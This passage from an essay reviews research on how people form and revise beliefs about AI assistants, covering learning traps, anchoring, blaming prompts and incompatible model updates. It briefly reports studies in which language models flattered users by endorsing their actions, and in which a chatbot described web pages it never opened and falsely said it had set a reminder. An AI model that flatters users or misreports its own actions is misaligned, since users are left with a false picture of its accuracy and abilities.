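If the trap begins with a hasty conclusion from an early loss, the order of the first few cases should matter. Liu, Newell and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Examining the Relationship Between Early Experience, Selective Attention, and the Formation of Learning Traps*, using a three-feature version of the bee task with 456 people. In package terms, one group saw red circles and red squares, then blue squares, but no blue circles until the nineteenth trial. The researchers expected this order to promote the trap, because colour alone seemed to explain everything up to that point. A second group saw all three good kinds before the first bad one, an order meant to prevent the trap. A third group saw the bees in random order. The table gives the share of people following each rule in a final test.

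| Feedback | Order of early cases | Full rule | One-feature rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Random | 72% | 5% |
| Full | Trap-promoting | 72% | 8% |
| Full | Trap-preventing | 84% | 4% |
| Only if approached | Random | 48% | 21% |
| Only if approached | Trap-promoting | 40% | 43% |
| Only if approached | Trap-preventing | 54% | 29% |

With selective feedback, the trap-promoting order doubled the share of people in the trap. With full feedback it did almost no harm, because people quickly saw their mistake. The order meant to prevent the trap did no better than a random order in this experiment. In a repeat with abstract images, it reduced the use of one-feature rules but didn't help more people find the full rule. It seems easier to mislead people with the first few cases than to protect them.

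Among people with selective feedback, those who mostly used a one-feature rule also scored lower. From a starting balance of 50 points, they finished with 98 on average, compared with 123 for those who mostly used the full rule.

Liu and colleagues also estimated from people's choices how they divided their attention. When feedback was selective, the trap-promoting order concentrated attention on one feature. *The role of attentional processes in the emergence and prevention of learning traps* measured attention more directly, with eye tracking, and also found that learners in the trap narrowed their gaze to a single feature. Changing how eye-catching the features were changed how many people fell into the trap, which suggests that narrow attention helps cause it. A shop owner who has decided that "legal" is what matters may likewise stop noticing how long her documents are.

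Full feedback doesn't correct every false belief, because people also have to use the evidence they receive. Even in the full-feedback groups, between an eighth and a quarter of people ended up following neither rule. Bordalo describes another experiment in which participants got a medical test result, predicted whether the disease was present, and then learned the truth. They kept ignoring how rare the disease was for up to 200 rounds.

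### When bad outcomes are common

Li and colleagues reversed the payoffs of the bee task so that three kinds of bee each lost participants 1 point and only one kind earned them points, 3 each time. With selective feedback, the odds of using the full rule in the final test were about eight times as high as in the original version. The researchers think frequent losses make people more attentive.

A simpler explanation is that in the reversed task, people's own choices expose them to evidence against their rule. In the original task, someone with a one-feature rule avoids too much and never learns about the rewards she misses. In the reversed task, the same kind of rule makes her approach too much. If she believes that all blue packages are good when only blue squares are, she keeps opening blue circles and losing a point each time. This suggests that people who rely too much on an AI assistant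 should find out sooner than people who rely on it too little, as long as they can recognise its mistakes.

In *The road not taken*, Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues (2026) tested whether it matters if people are seeking gains or avoiding losses. Participants drew coloured balls from two identical bags. The first 16 draws followed a fixed sequence that showed one bag three times as often as the other, which gave people the false impression that the bags differed. They then made 84 draws of their own. In the first experiment, with 300 people, one colour earned money and the other did nothing. In the second, with 301 people, one colour cost them money they had supposedly earned earlier.

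When people were seeking gains, the false impression faded. On average, they ended up thinking the bags differed by 2 to 4 percentage points, which was statistically indistinguishable from no difference. When they were avoiding losses, the result depended on how common losses were. If three draws in four cost money, people tried both bags and the impression disappeared. If only one in four did, they still thought at the end that the bags differed by 7 points.

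These effects are small. Individual estimates also varied so widely that the gap between the 4 points left over in one experiment and the 7 in the other doesn't establish that avoiding losses is worse than seeking gains. The comparison within the second experiment is more convincing. When things mostly go well, people have little reason to try the alternative. A user who finds an assistant that rarely fails may likewise never try another, though nobody in the study was judging an AI.

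### Why children fall into the trap less often

Liquin and Gopnik (2021), in *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults in an approach-avoid task*, turned the trap into a game that young children could play. Players decided which of 16 blocks to put on a machine. Most kinds of block earned a star or a sticker, but one kind, defined by its colour and pattern together, took away two. In a first study with 42 adults, 69% ended up with a rule based on one feature, and only 10% with the full rule based on both.

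A later study compared 45 adults with 64 children aged four to seven. Early in the game, the researchers asked players to guess whether each block was good before they saw the result. Children and adults made similar guesses, but children were more willing to try blocks they expected to be bad. According to the researchers' statistical model, adults tried such blocks about 6% of the time, six- and seven-year-olds 28% of the time, and four- and five-year-olds 76% of the time. Both groups of children were more likely than the adults to learn the full rule.

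The children had some help because the experimenter sorted the blocks they had tried into good and bad piles, which stayed in view, while the adults played online without piles. But once the researchers accounted for how many blocks each player had tried, age made no further difference, so exploration probably explains most of the children's advantage. In another study, adults who received the kind of evidence that children usually generate learned like children. *Overcoming Learning Traps Through Social Learning* (Hayes, Young and colleagues, 2025) advises caution about that result because the players also got hints about the rule.

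The children learned more than the adults but finished with fewer rewards. Adults averaged 11.2 stars, six- and seven-year-olds 10.5 stickers, and four- and five-year-olds 8.8. In a game this short, the adults' caution was reasonable. By the same calculation as before, a player who is 90% sure that a kind of block is bad, and who would lose two stars if it is, needs to expect more than 17 further blocks of that kind for a test to be worthwhile, and the game contained only four of each. Someone who will use an assistant every day for years has far more chances to use what a test teaches them, and could reasonably experiment more, as the youngest children did.

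### Watching someone else

More practice alone rarely gets people out of the trap. In one experiment by Budiono and colleagues, 19 people who were in the trap after 64 learning trials did 64 more on their own, and none found the full rule.

Other participants continued with a partner, a computer program, whose choices they could see but whose results they could not. When the partner followed the full rule, about a third of the 25 people who had been in the trap found that rule too. When it followed the other one-feature rule, more than 90% of 24 people stayed in the trap, even though the partner kept approaching bees that they were wrongly avoiding. The shop owner and her brother are in this second situation. Each could learn from watching the other, but might simply conclude that the other was using the assistant badly.

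Hayes and colleagues got more encouraging results. Nearly 40% of people in the trap switched to the full rule after watching someone use it, and in a second experiment many also escaped after watching someone use a different one-feature rule. People who already knew the full rule didn't abandon it after watching someone use a worse one. The two teams' results may differ because Hayes and colleagues gave participants a separate phase in which they only watched, while the other team's participants had to watch and play at once.

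In a follow-up, *Decision rule inference limits social escape from learning traps*, Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis (2025) conclude that the main obstacle is working out what rule the other person is following. Working this out is probably even harder with chat assistants, because most people use them alone and their colleagues see only the finished work.

### Two opposite errors about the same assistant

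Suppose an assistant is right 70% of the time, and its errors are independent of one another. One user gives up if it fails twice in a row within her first three tries. That happens if the first two answers are wrong, or if the first is right and the next two are wrong:

0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.153

So 15.3% of users like her will leave, having seen the assistant succeed either never, or once in three tries, and they learn nothing more about it. If everyone else stays and eventually learns the true rate, the average estimate across all users settles at about 61%. The group still underrates the assistant, even though each user has drawn a fair conclusion from what she saw.

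A second user keeps using it but notices only half of its errors. Out of 100 answers, 70 are right, 15 are wrong and she knows it, and 15 are wrong and she counts them as successes. She sees a success rate of 85%. In general, if r is the share of right answers and d is the share of errors she notices, then

apparent success = r + (1 − r)(1 − d)

More use makes her more confident in the 85% estimate but doesn't bring it closer to 70%. The hot stove argument implied that flattering first impressions correct themselves because people keep trying what they like, but this happens only if they notice the failures. Unnoticed errors also make people less likely to quit. If the first user had noticed only half the errors, her chance of quitting within three tries would have fallen from 15.3% to about 4%.

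The formula also implies that an assistant can appear to improve when it has become less accurate. Suppose a new version is right only 60% of the time but writes so smoothly that the user notices just one error in five. Its apparent success rate is 92%, compared with 85% for the old version.

These numbers are invented, but the medical-question study showed that people do miss many of an AI's errors. The study didn't follow people over time, so it is an inference that a good opinion can last for months because errors go unnoticed. The inference is fairly safe, since people can hardly revise their opinion in response to errors they never see.

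### Agreement as a substitute for feedback

People who can't find out whether an answer is right still have to decide how far to trust the system that gave it. Zhuoran Lu and Ming Yin studied how they decide in three randomised experiments, reported in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback Is Limited* (2021). When participants had no information about a model's performance, the more it agreed with them on cases they felt confident about, the more they relied on it in other cases. This effect changed once they learned the model's overall accuracy, and it also depended on how confident they were in the cases where they and the model disagreed.

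So this step has been tested with AI directly, though with models that made predictions, not with chat assistants. It isn't a foolish method. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the person is right with probability h, the model is right with probability m, and their errors are independent. Then they agree with probability

h × m + (1 − h) × (1 − m)

If she is right 95% of the time, she will agree with a 90% accurate model on 86% of questions and with a 70% accurate model on 68%, a gap wide enough to tell the two apart. If she is right only 60% of the time, she will agree with them on 58% and 54% of questions, and she would need a great many questions to see any difference. It is therefore sensible for her to rely on the cases she feels confident about, provided her confidence is justified.

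If it isn't, the method can pick the wrong model. Suppose she holds popular misconceptions and is right only 30% of the time, though she feels sure. She will agree with the 90% model on 34% of questions and with the 70% model on 42%, so the worse model looks better to her. If a model has learned the same misconceptions from its training text, their errors aren't independent either, and they will agree most where both are wrong. Even a well-informed person can judge a model this way only on topics she already knows. A nurse who finds that an assistant is right about nursing has learned little about the quality of its tax advice, where she needs help.

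Chat assistants add a problem because, unlike a fixed prediction model, they can adapt their answers to the user's opinions. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng, Cinoo Lee and colleagues found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives, people who got flattering replies became more convinced that they were in the right. They also rated those replies as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

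Personal conflicts have no established correct answers, so this study can't show that the participants misjudged the model's accuracy. But if an assistant tends to agree with whatever people already think, they can learn almost nothing from its agreement about how often it is right.

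## How people respond when an AI system surprises them

People with selective experience of an AI system can keep a false belief about it because they don't see the evidence against it. But they often keep the belief even after they see the system do something they were sure it wouldn't do.

### Seven responses to contrary evidence

Chinn and Brewer (1993), in *The Role of Anomalous Data in Knowledge Acquisition*, collected cases in which scientists, other adults and schoolchildren faced evidence that contradicted their theories. They sorted the reactions into seven kinds, only one of which involves giving up a central belief. None of the cases involves AI, but the scheme is easy to apply there. Suppose a charity manager believes that an assistant summarises reports accurately, and one day a summary gives the wrong total for last year's donations.

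| Response | What the manager might do |
|---|---|
| Ignore the evidence | Correct the total and think no more about it |
| Reject it | Decide that the summary is right and the report contains a misprint |
| Exclude it | Say that totals are arithmetic, and her belief was only about summarising |
| Put it aside | Admit that she can't explain it, but assume that an explanation will turn up |
| Reinterpret it | Accept that the total is wrong, but blame her own hasty prompt |
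| Change a detail | Conclude that the assistant summarises accurately except when a report contains scanned tables |
| Change the theory | Conclude that its summaries sound right whether or not they are |

People can be inventive in defending a theory. Some students who believed that heavy objects fall faster watched a teacher drop two blocks of different weights. The blocks seemed to land together. Several students replied that the blocks must weigh the same, and two said that the difference was too small to see over such a short drop. In another study, 45% of chemistry undergraduates who got correct but unexpected results said the results were wrong, and nearly half of those students could give only a vague reason or none. One student read evidence designed to contradict the theory that a meteor caused a mass extinction, wrote that it further proved the theory, and rated the theory more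 believable than before.

Chinn and Brewer later tested the scheme in *An Empirical-Test of a Taxonomy of Responses to Anomalous Data in Science* (1998), found general support for it and added an eighth response. A synthesis by Potvin, described by Research Outreach, lists 11 responses. One is "belief decrease", in which people keep their theory but are less convinced of it. This may be the most natural response to an AI's mistake, since many beliefs about AI concern how often it is right.

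Chinn and Brewer wrote about science lessons, where the teacher knows which theory is correct, so a student who protects a different one has failed to learn. The charity manager has no one to tell her which belief is correct, and some of the responses that protect hers could be right. For example, the report may contain a misprint. If the assistant goes wrong only on scanned tables, adding that exception to her belief gives her a better picture of its error boundary than distrusting all its summaries would. Scientists defend their theories in the same ways, often with good reason. Chinn and Brewer quote the physicist Richard Muller, who estimated that anyone who dismisses every claim of a great discovery will be right 95% of the time.

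### When the prompt takes the blame

A user can draw a conclusion about an assistant from a wrong answer only if she also assumes that her prompt was clear, that she attached the right file and that she knows the right answer. Philosophers call these assumptions auxiliary hypotheses. Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, argues that a rational person will often blame one of them instead of the main belief.

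Astronomers have kept a theory after a surprising observation, with both good and bad results. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, Le Verrier and Adams kept the theory and calculated that an unseen planet could be pulling on it. Observers then found Neptune. Le Verrier later tried to explain a deviation in Mercury's orbit the same way, but the planet he proposed, Vulcan, doesn't exist. Mercury's orbit made sense only after Einstein replaced Newton's theory.

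Bayes' rule shows how much a user should blame the assistant for a failure and how much she should blame her prompt. Suppose she thinks there is a 0.9 probability that the assistant is reliable at a task and, independently, a 0.5 probability that her prompt was bad. A reliable assistant with a good prompt fails with probability 0.1, and in every other case the probability of failure is 0.9. If the assistant fails, her probability that it is reliable should fall from 0.9 to about 0.83, and her probability that the prompt was bad should rise from 0.5 to about 0.83.

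| Assistant | Prompt | Probability before | Chance of failure | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Good | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.045 | 0.083 |
| Reliable | Bad | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.405 | 0.750 |
| Unreliable | Good | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.045 | 0.083 |
| Unreliable | Bad | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.045 | 0.083 |

The products add up to 0.54, and dividing each by that sum gives the last column. Her belief that the assistant is reliable is now 0.083 + 0.750, or about 0.83, only slightly lower than before. Her belief that the prompt was bad has risen from 0.5 to 0.83. If she had been sure that the prompt was good, the calculation would have been

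0.9 × 0.1 / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.5

So she keeps most of her confidence in the assistant because she doubts the prompt, and she has made no reasoning error. Her confidence also falls more slowly with repeated failures. If each new prompt has the same 50% chance of being bad, it takes four failures in a row to bring her confidence below 0.5, whereas if she is sure of her prompts, two failures bring it down to 0.1.

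She can reasonably blame the prompt if she had reason to doubt it before she saw the answer, and if a prompt like that would make even a reliable assistant fail. She can also test the excuse by rewriting the prompt until she is sure it is good. If the assistant then succeeds, her belief that it is reliable should rise from 0.83 to 0.98, and if it fails again, her belief should fall to 0.36. The excuse becomes unreasonable when she never runs this test, or when she looks for faults in her prompts only after bad answers. In this example, a failure with a prompt that is certainly bad is no evidence about the assistant, so someone who can always find a decisive fault afterwards will keep believing the assistant is reliable however often it fails.

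Even if she is right to blame the prompt, she can end up with a belief that misleads her in practice. The "reliable" assistant in this example still fails on half of the prompts she writes. Unless she learns to write better ones, she needs to judge the assistant by how well it does with her own prompts.

Gershman's account requires people to favour side assumptions that would make the surprising result almost certain, and there is evidence that they do. Four-year-olds who saw a cause work only some of the time inferred that something hidden was blocking it, rather than attributing the failures to chance. Adults also seem to prefer explanations that don't involve chance. This research didn't involve AI, but the same preference could easily mislead users of language models, whose answers vary by chance. A user who changes one word of a prompt and then gets a good answer may think the change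 caused it when it was only luck.

The calculation shows that someone who keeps a belief after a failure isn't necessarily reasoning their way to the conclusion they want, but Gershman doesn't deny that people sometimes do this.

### Whether first impressions last

If a strong belief can shift blame elsewhere, the order in which people see a system's strengths and weaknesses should matter. Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance*, using a tool that searched cooking videos for particular actions and ingredients. In the final sample, 110 students used the tool to check whether kitchen staff were following a set of rules. Four of the rules involved things the tool recognised well, such as carrots, and four involved things it often got wrong, such as pineapples. About half the students saw the tool's strengths first, and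 the rest saw its weaknesses first.

Students who began with the tool's strengths made more mistakes about the rules than students who began with its weaknesses. Nourani and colleagues think a good first impression made the first group rely on the tool too much. Students who began with the weaknesses underestimated how well the tool recognised the things it was good at, and they were less confident in those estimates. The order made no detectable difference to estimates of the tool's weak points. Showing some students explanations of the tool's output didn't remove the effect of order on their mistakes.

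Neither order gave students a good model of the tool. When they predicted whether it would match a particular video frame to a search, they were right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Order also had a modest effect, explaining about 6% of the variation in mistakes and in estimates of the tool's strengths. Fatigue may have contributed to the difference in mistakes, because the students who began with the strengths dealt with the harder rules last.

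First impressions mattered much less in a larger pair of experiments, with 713 people, reported in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction* (Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues, 2026). Participants saw blurred photographs in which a fictional AI system had supposedly drawn a box around a face. They had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. In the first experiment, the boxes were right 60% of the time overall. For some people, the boxes' accuracy rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second, and for others it fell from 80% to 40%.

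People who met most of the errors early agreed slightly less with the system's wrong boxes on difficult photographs. Their agreement, measured by overlap, was 19%, compared with 24% in the other groups. All groups gave the system almost the same rating for accuracy and trustworthiness, about 3.1 out of 7. In the second experiment, which had one session before an announced update and one after, the system's accuracy in the first session had no detectable effect on agreement in the second.

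The two teams' results may differ because only one task made people check all of the system's output. Participants in the photograph task had to judge every box for themselves, so a bad start couldn't keep them from noticing later successes. Students with the video tool chose which searches to run and which videos to watch, so they could miss its errors if they trusted it. First impressions of a chat assistant probably work more like those of the video tool, because users choose both what to ask and what to check.

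### Which beliefs change with use

As people use a system for longer, they seem to correct details of how they think it works more readily than their general idea of it. In *How it Works*, Tullio, Dey and colleagues (2007) followed eight office workers for six weeks as they used a system that predicted how interruptible their managers were. The researchers interviewed the workers about how the system worked and compared their answers with how it actually worked. By the end, the workers had dropped some misconceptions about what information the system used, but the overall structure of their models had stayed much the same.

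Chinn and Brewer would call this changing a detail. It may reflect the evidence available to the workers as much as any stubbornness. People can tell from a system's predictions that it doesn't use a particular source of information, but few everyday events reveal how it combines the information it does use. A study of eight people and one office system from 2007 can't establish a general rule, and the interviews may have made the workers think harder about the system than they otherwise would have.

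Villareale, Harteveld and Zhu (2022), in *I Want To See How Smart This AI Really Is*, observed belief change over a much shorter period. They had 20 students who knew little about AI play a drawing game in pairs. One player drew a secret word, and the other had to guess it before a neural network did. Each pair played three matches of at least six rounds, talked through their thinking, and answered questions after each match. If a pair agreed that a strategy worked, the researchers asked them not to use it in the next match, so the players had to explore more than ordinary users would.

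Some pairs started from familiar ideas, such as databases or pattern recognition, and made them more specific. After the network recognised a drawing that looked nothing like a motorcycle, one player concluded that it had learned from people's drawings in a similar game. This was close to the truth, since it was trained on millions of sketches. Another pair won several rounds in a row with simple drawings and concluded that the network's database held photorealistic images. Both pairs kept the idea of a database and revised only their view of its contents.

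Other pairs based their beliefs on what happened in the game. One pair first thought that the network picked up on basic shapes, then that it used the centre of the canvas, then the corners, then that it could predict an unfinished drawing, and finally that it was learning their strategies. They hardly used their earlier conclusions when forming new ones. Another pair was more systematic. After deciding that the network relied on the overall shape, they tried to disrupt that shape by drawing things upside down or adding extra parts.

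The same evidence sometimes affected people differently. In one pair, a player came to believe that the network narrowed down its guesses according to how confident it was. The player's partner, who saw the same rounds, said at the end that their answer hadn't changed and that the network just took images and learned from them.

When players did change their minds after a surprise, they made sense of it by comparing the network with another system, such as a chess program, or the latest round with earlier ones. Some compared the network with themselves, and one concluded that it didn't judge scale the way people do. Comparing the network with oneself could weaken human projection by drawing attention to how the system and a person differ. However, Villareale and colleagues didn't score the accuracy of anyone's beliefs, so the pair that changed its mind most often may have understood the network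 no better than the player who never did.

### Whether people learn from an AI's record as they do from a person's

People might be slow to revise their beliefs about AI because they treat its successes and failures differently from a person's. Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, tested this in an online experiment with 900 people, 810 of whom they analysed. Each participant saw 24 sequences of eight results, each a success or a failure, and decided after each sequence whether to count on the next result being a success. Everyone saw the same sequences, but one group was told that they came from AI models predicting stock prices, another that they came from people predicting stock prices, and a third that they came from dice rolls, which succeeded if they beat a hidden threshold.

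The researchers compared sequences made up mostly of successes with their mirror images, in which every success became a failure. People were more likely to count on a success after the mostly successful sequences, by 61 percentage points when the source was a human, 56 when it was an AI, and 30 when it was dice. The gap between AI and humans wasn't statistically significant in a simple comparison, but it was in a regression that used every decision. When the successes came late in a sequence instead of early, people were about 14 points less likely to count on another success from the dice, but the timing made hardly any difference when the source was an AI or a person.

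Herold and colleagues conclude that people see AI as "quasi-human". Their findings give little reason to think that people learn much more slowly from an AI's record than from a person's. But the participants formed a first impression from eight results rather than revising a belief they had held for months.

The dice results also suggest that people can misjudge how informative a record is. If all six thresholds are equally likely, a source with six successes in eight rolls has about a 70% chance of succeeding again, and one with two successes has about a 30% chance. The dice group therefore had good reason to follow the record. Success at guessing the next day's movement of random stocks is much weaker evidence of skill, because these movements are nearly unpredictable. People reacted least to what was probably the most informative record, apparently because they thought dice had no ability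 that a record could reveal.

### What a false description leaves behind

Most people get some idea of how good an assistant is from advertising, rankings or colleagues before they use it. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) tested how long such ideas last. Each of the 162 participants used one of six language models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the newest being GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. An introductory page described the model either correctly or as a better or worse one from the same company. Participants then used it to recreate a picture, write a message to a recruiter and invent funny acronyms.

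Before starting, people who had read an overly flattering description of their model rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, while those who had read an overly modest one rated it at 4.79. After the three tasks, the gap had narrowed but not closed. The quality of people's work depended on which model they had actually used, and the description had no significant effect.

The quality of a participant's work also didn't predict how much their rating of the model changed. Ratings rose when people felt the model had exceeded their expectations or when they had become more confident about working with it. Morabito and colleagues conclude from this that users are still rating the model by how it was presented to them rather than by how well it works.

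That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. An ideal learner would also revise her opinion according to the difference between what she expected and what she saw, so good work should raise it only if she expected worse. The description was also reasonable evidence, since it gave scores based on public rankings and participants couldn't have known that it might be about another model. Three tasks shouldn't necessarily outweigh it. The quality scores came from GPT-5, which agreed only modestly with human judges (as the judges did with one another), and noisy scores can hide a real relationship. A safer conclusion is that an hour or so of use may not be enough to undo the effect of a false description.

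The description also affected how people used the model, and so what evidence they got about it. On the acronym task, people given the flattering description sent more and shorter requests and submitted answers closer to the model's wording. Those given the modest description wrote longer messages and contributed more themselves. Two people may therefore form different impressions of the same model partly because they used it differently.

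### How regular users live with failures

People who keep using an assistant after it has failed them may still have changed their minds about it. *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (Viana, Erickson and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 36 graduate student workers at an American university, 35 of whom used language models, and describes continued use as a repeating cycle. A failure, such as an invented fact, makes the user aware of a risk. She limits the risk, perhaps by checking the output or not using the assistant for certain tasks. Then she finds a reason to accept the risk that remains, such as the time she saves or the fear of falling behind colleagues, and continues until the next failure.

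Viana and colleagues also cite earlier research on forgiveness between people and machines. According to that research, users who see a system as a social actor that can make mistakes forgive its errors, and so tolerate evidence that would otherwise make them reconsider its reliability. This would be another kind of human projection. A colleague who apologises for a mistake will probably try not to repeat it, but an assistant's apology may have no effect on what it does in the next conversation.

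The cycle suggests that people who keep using an assistant after it makes mistakes may be using it more carefully. A student who stops asking for references but still asks for help with grammar has changed her model of the assistant, even though she may open it as often as before. Interviews with students at one university can't establish how common this is or whether the precautions work, but they are a reason not to treat continued use as proof that someone has ignored the evidence.

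### Whether slow revision is a mistake

How fast people should revise a belief depends partly on what kind of belief it is. Someone who thinks that a coding agent can't read a certain folder should drop that belief the first time she sees the agent read it. Someone who thinks that an assistant is right nine times in ten should expect some errors. If errors are independent, such an assistant has an 88% chance of making at least one error across twenty answers, so a single error gives little reason to revise that belief. Three errors in ten answers are stronger evidence against it. An assistant that is right 90% of the time will make three or more errors in ten answers only 7% of the time, while one that is right 70% of the time will do so 62% of the time.

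Variable answers therefore justify some delay in revising a model, but people can use them to justify too much. Chinn and Brewer describe experiments by Michael Gorman in which people tried to discover a rule after hearing that results contradicting their guess had a 20% chance of being wrong. They often rejected such results as errors. Suppose a person is 90% sure of her rule, and a contrary result has a 20% chance of appearing if the rule is right and an 80% chance if it is wrong. One such result should lower her confidence to 69%, a second to 36% and a third to 12%. Even with errors this common, she should be ready to give up the rule after two or three contrary results.

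The best direct evidence that people revise their beliefs about AI too slowly comes from the multi-task experiment by Biswas and colleagues, where participants updated about half as much as Bayes' rule required. But people can also react too strongly, as some parents may have done after the chatbot Dewey gave a few absurd replies. The other studies of surprise don't compare people's revisions with what the evidence justified, so they can't show whether those revisions were too slow.

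A small change in belief can also change what a person should do. In the earlier example, one failure with a doubtful prompt lowers the user's belief that the assistant is reliable only from 0.9 to 0.83. For her next prompt, which she has written with care, the chance of a right answer falls from 82% to 77%. If a wrong answer does her four times as much harm as a right one does good, using an answer unchecked is worthwhile only when that chance is at least 80%. She should therefore start checking the assistant's answers after a single failure, even though she still has good reason to think it is reliable.

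## What happens when the system changes

Most experiments so far have tracked people's beliefs about a system that stayed the same. But real AI systems get updates, and an update can suddenly make a correct conceptual model wrong.

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses an AI that is 95% accurate at predicting which discharged patients will return to hospital. After a year, she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes mistakes on elderly patients. Her trust was well founded, but it will now lead her to accept wrong predictions about these patients.

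### How a better system can lead to worse decisions

Programmers call an update backward compatible if older software still works with it. By analogy, Bansal and colleagues call an AI update compatible if it introduces no new errors, and they measure this with a score:

compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right

An update might raise the number of cases a system gets right from 80 to 85 out of 100, but make it fail 10 of the 80 it used to get right.

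| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Old version wrong | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

Compatibility is 70/80 = 0.875. A user who knew exactly when to trust the old version, and judges the new one the same way, now trusts 10 wrong answers and ignores 15 right ones.

Suppose she gains 4 cents for accepting a right answer, loses 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and gets nothing for cases she works out herself. With the old version she earned 80 × 4 = 320 cents, or $3.20. With the new one she earns 70 × 4 − 10 × 16 = 120 cents, or $1.20. If she learned the new error boundary, she would earn $3.40. The penalty makes the drop in earnings larger, but even without it she would earn only $2.80, because ten of the 80 answers she accepts are now wrong.

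Bansal and colleagues used these payments in an experiment. Online workers played a game in which an AI called Marvin labelled objects as defective or not. The true labels were random, so players couldn't learn the task itself, only when to trust Marvin. After 75 of the 150 rounds, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. For some players the update was compatible, so Marvin might go from failing on blue squares to failing only on small blue squares. For others, it introduced new errors. Players did better with the compatible update than with no update, and worse with the incompatible one, although their results levelled off again as they learned when Marvin now failed.

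The experiment is good evidence that people keep using an outdated model for a while, but weaker evidence that the extra accuracy wasn't worth the disruption. Over the last 75 rounds, a player who understood Marvin perfectly could expect to earn $2.40 without the update and $2.55 with it. Accepting one wrong answer by mistake would reduce the $2.55 to $2.39, so players could hardly have earned more with the incompatible update in so few rounds.

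### Training an update to be compatible

Ordinary training doesn't produce compatible updates by itself. Bansal and colleagues trained two kinds of model to predict reoffending, hospital deaths and unpaid loans, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The versions trained on more data performed better in all six comparisons, but their compatibility with the earlier versions ranged from only 0.40 to 0.76. Most updates involve a smaller change than a 25-fold increase in data, so these scores may be unusually low.

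Training normally gives the model a penalty L on each example, which is larger the less probability the model gave to the right answer. The previous version's answers play no part in it. Bansal and colleagues changed the penalty to

L × (1 + λ) if the old version got the example right, and L if it didn't

With λ = 3, an error counts four times as much if the old version did not make it too. Raising λ at first improved compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but very high compatibility made the new version noticeably less accurate.

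This method penalizes all new errors equally, but an error can break a user's expectations only where she trusted the old version. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) therefore adjusts the penalty for each user. This improved the trade-off on average, though the amount varied widely between users.

### Updates to language models

Language models also lose some right answers when they improve. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared old and new versions of small open models. In one update, the old version correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, and the new one named the howler monkey. In five updates that raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 percentage points, the new versions failed 17 to 40 short programming problems that the old versions had solved. The old versions had solved 121 to 296 of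 the 500 problems.

Sheng and Lu tried to predict which answers would go wrong, using measures such as the new model's confidence and how much its probabilities had changed. No measure worked best for every task and update. Users can't see these internal measures, so they have even less information for making such predictions.

How compatible a new model is with the old one can also depend on how a request is worded. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search. GPT-5 Mini got wrong 28.0% of the judgements that GPT-4o Mini had made correctly when given one prompt, and 11.5% when given another. People who word their requests differently may therefore experience the same update differently.

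Users may not know that a system has changed. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) describes a study in which researchers asked chatbots the same questions every day in September and October 2026. Partway through, Mistral moved the researchers' account to a new version of its chatbot. The most visible sign was that the private mode had a new name. The chatbot's comments on presidential actions became almost three times as long, and the average score it gave them fell from 3.20 to 2.50.

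### Mistakes about what a product can do

A person's conceptual model can also fail when she moves between products or settings, because the same language model may have web access in one and not in another. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2025) looked for such mistakes in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with a free chatbot from 2023 and 2024. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but could only read and write text within a single conversation. Language models screened 11,429 conversations that included Python code. The researchers checked the 754 left after screening and cleaning, and found at least one of eight apparent misconceptions in 450.

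| What the user seemed to expect of the chatbot | Conversations |
|---|---|
| It can read web pages and other online sources | 221 |
| It works out sums and equations as a calculator does | 85 |
| It can run code | 84 |
| It can produce images, plots, audio or video | 62 |
| It remembers earlier conversations | 8 |
| It can act on the user's own computer | 7 |
| It knows the latest versions of software | 6 |
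| It clears the conversation on command | 5 |

O'Brien and colleagues inferred these beliefs from prompts and couldn't ask anyone what they thought. Someone who asks a chatbot to run code may be testing whether it can, or may have pasted in a homework question without thinking about it. The screening also missed some cases, so the counts don't show how common each belief is.

The chatbot often failed to correct the mistake. It explicitly said it couldn't do something in 63% of the conversations where people expected images or other non-text output, but in only 25% of those where they expected it to read something online. It sometimes described pages it had never opened, and when one user asked for a reminder in two days, it replied that it had set one. Of the users who seemed to expect web access, 18% did so in more than one conversation, while nobody repeated the mistake about images. People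 may correct a belief more easily when the failure is obvious. But users who got a refusal may also have stopped using the chatbot, and so disappeared from the records without learning anything.

Whether a belief about what an assistant can do is mistaken depends on the product and the date. In 2023 OpenAI gave ChatGPT a tool for running Python, at first only for paying subscribers who switched it on, so for a time ChatGPT could run code in some accounts but not others. Someone who learned from the WildChat chatbot that assistants can't open web pages would now be wrong about many of them, and might never ask one to try.

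### Using several models at once

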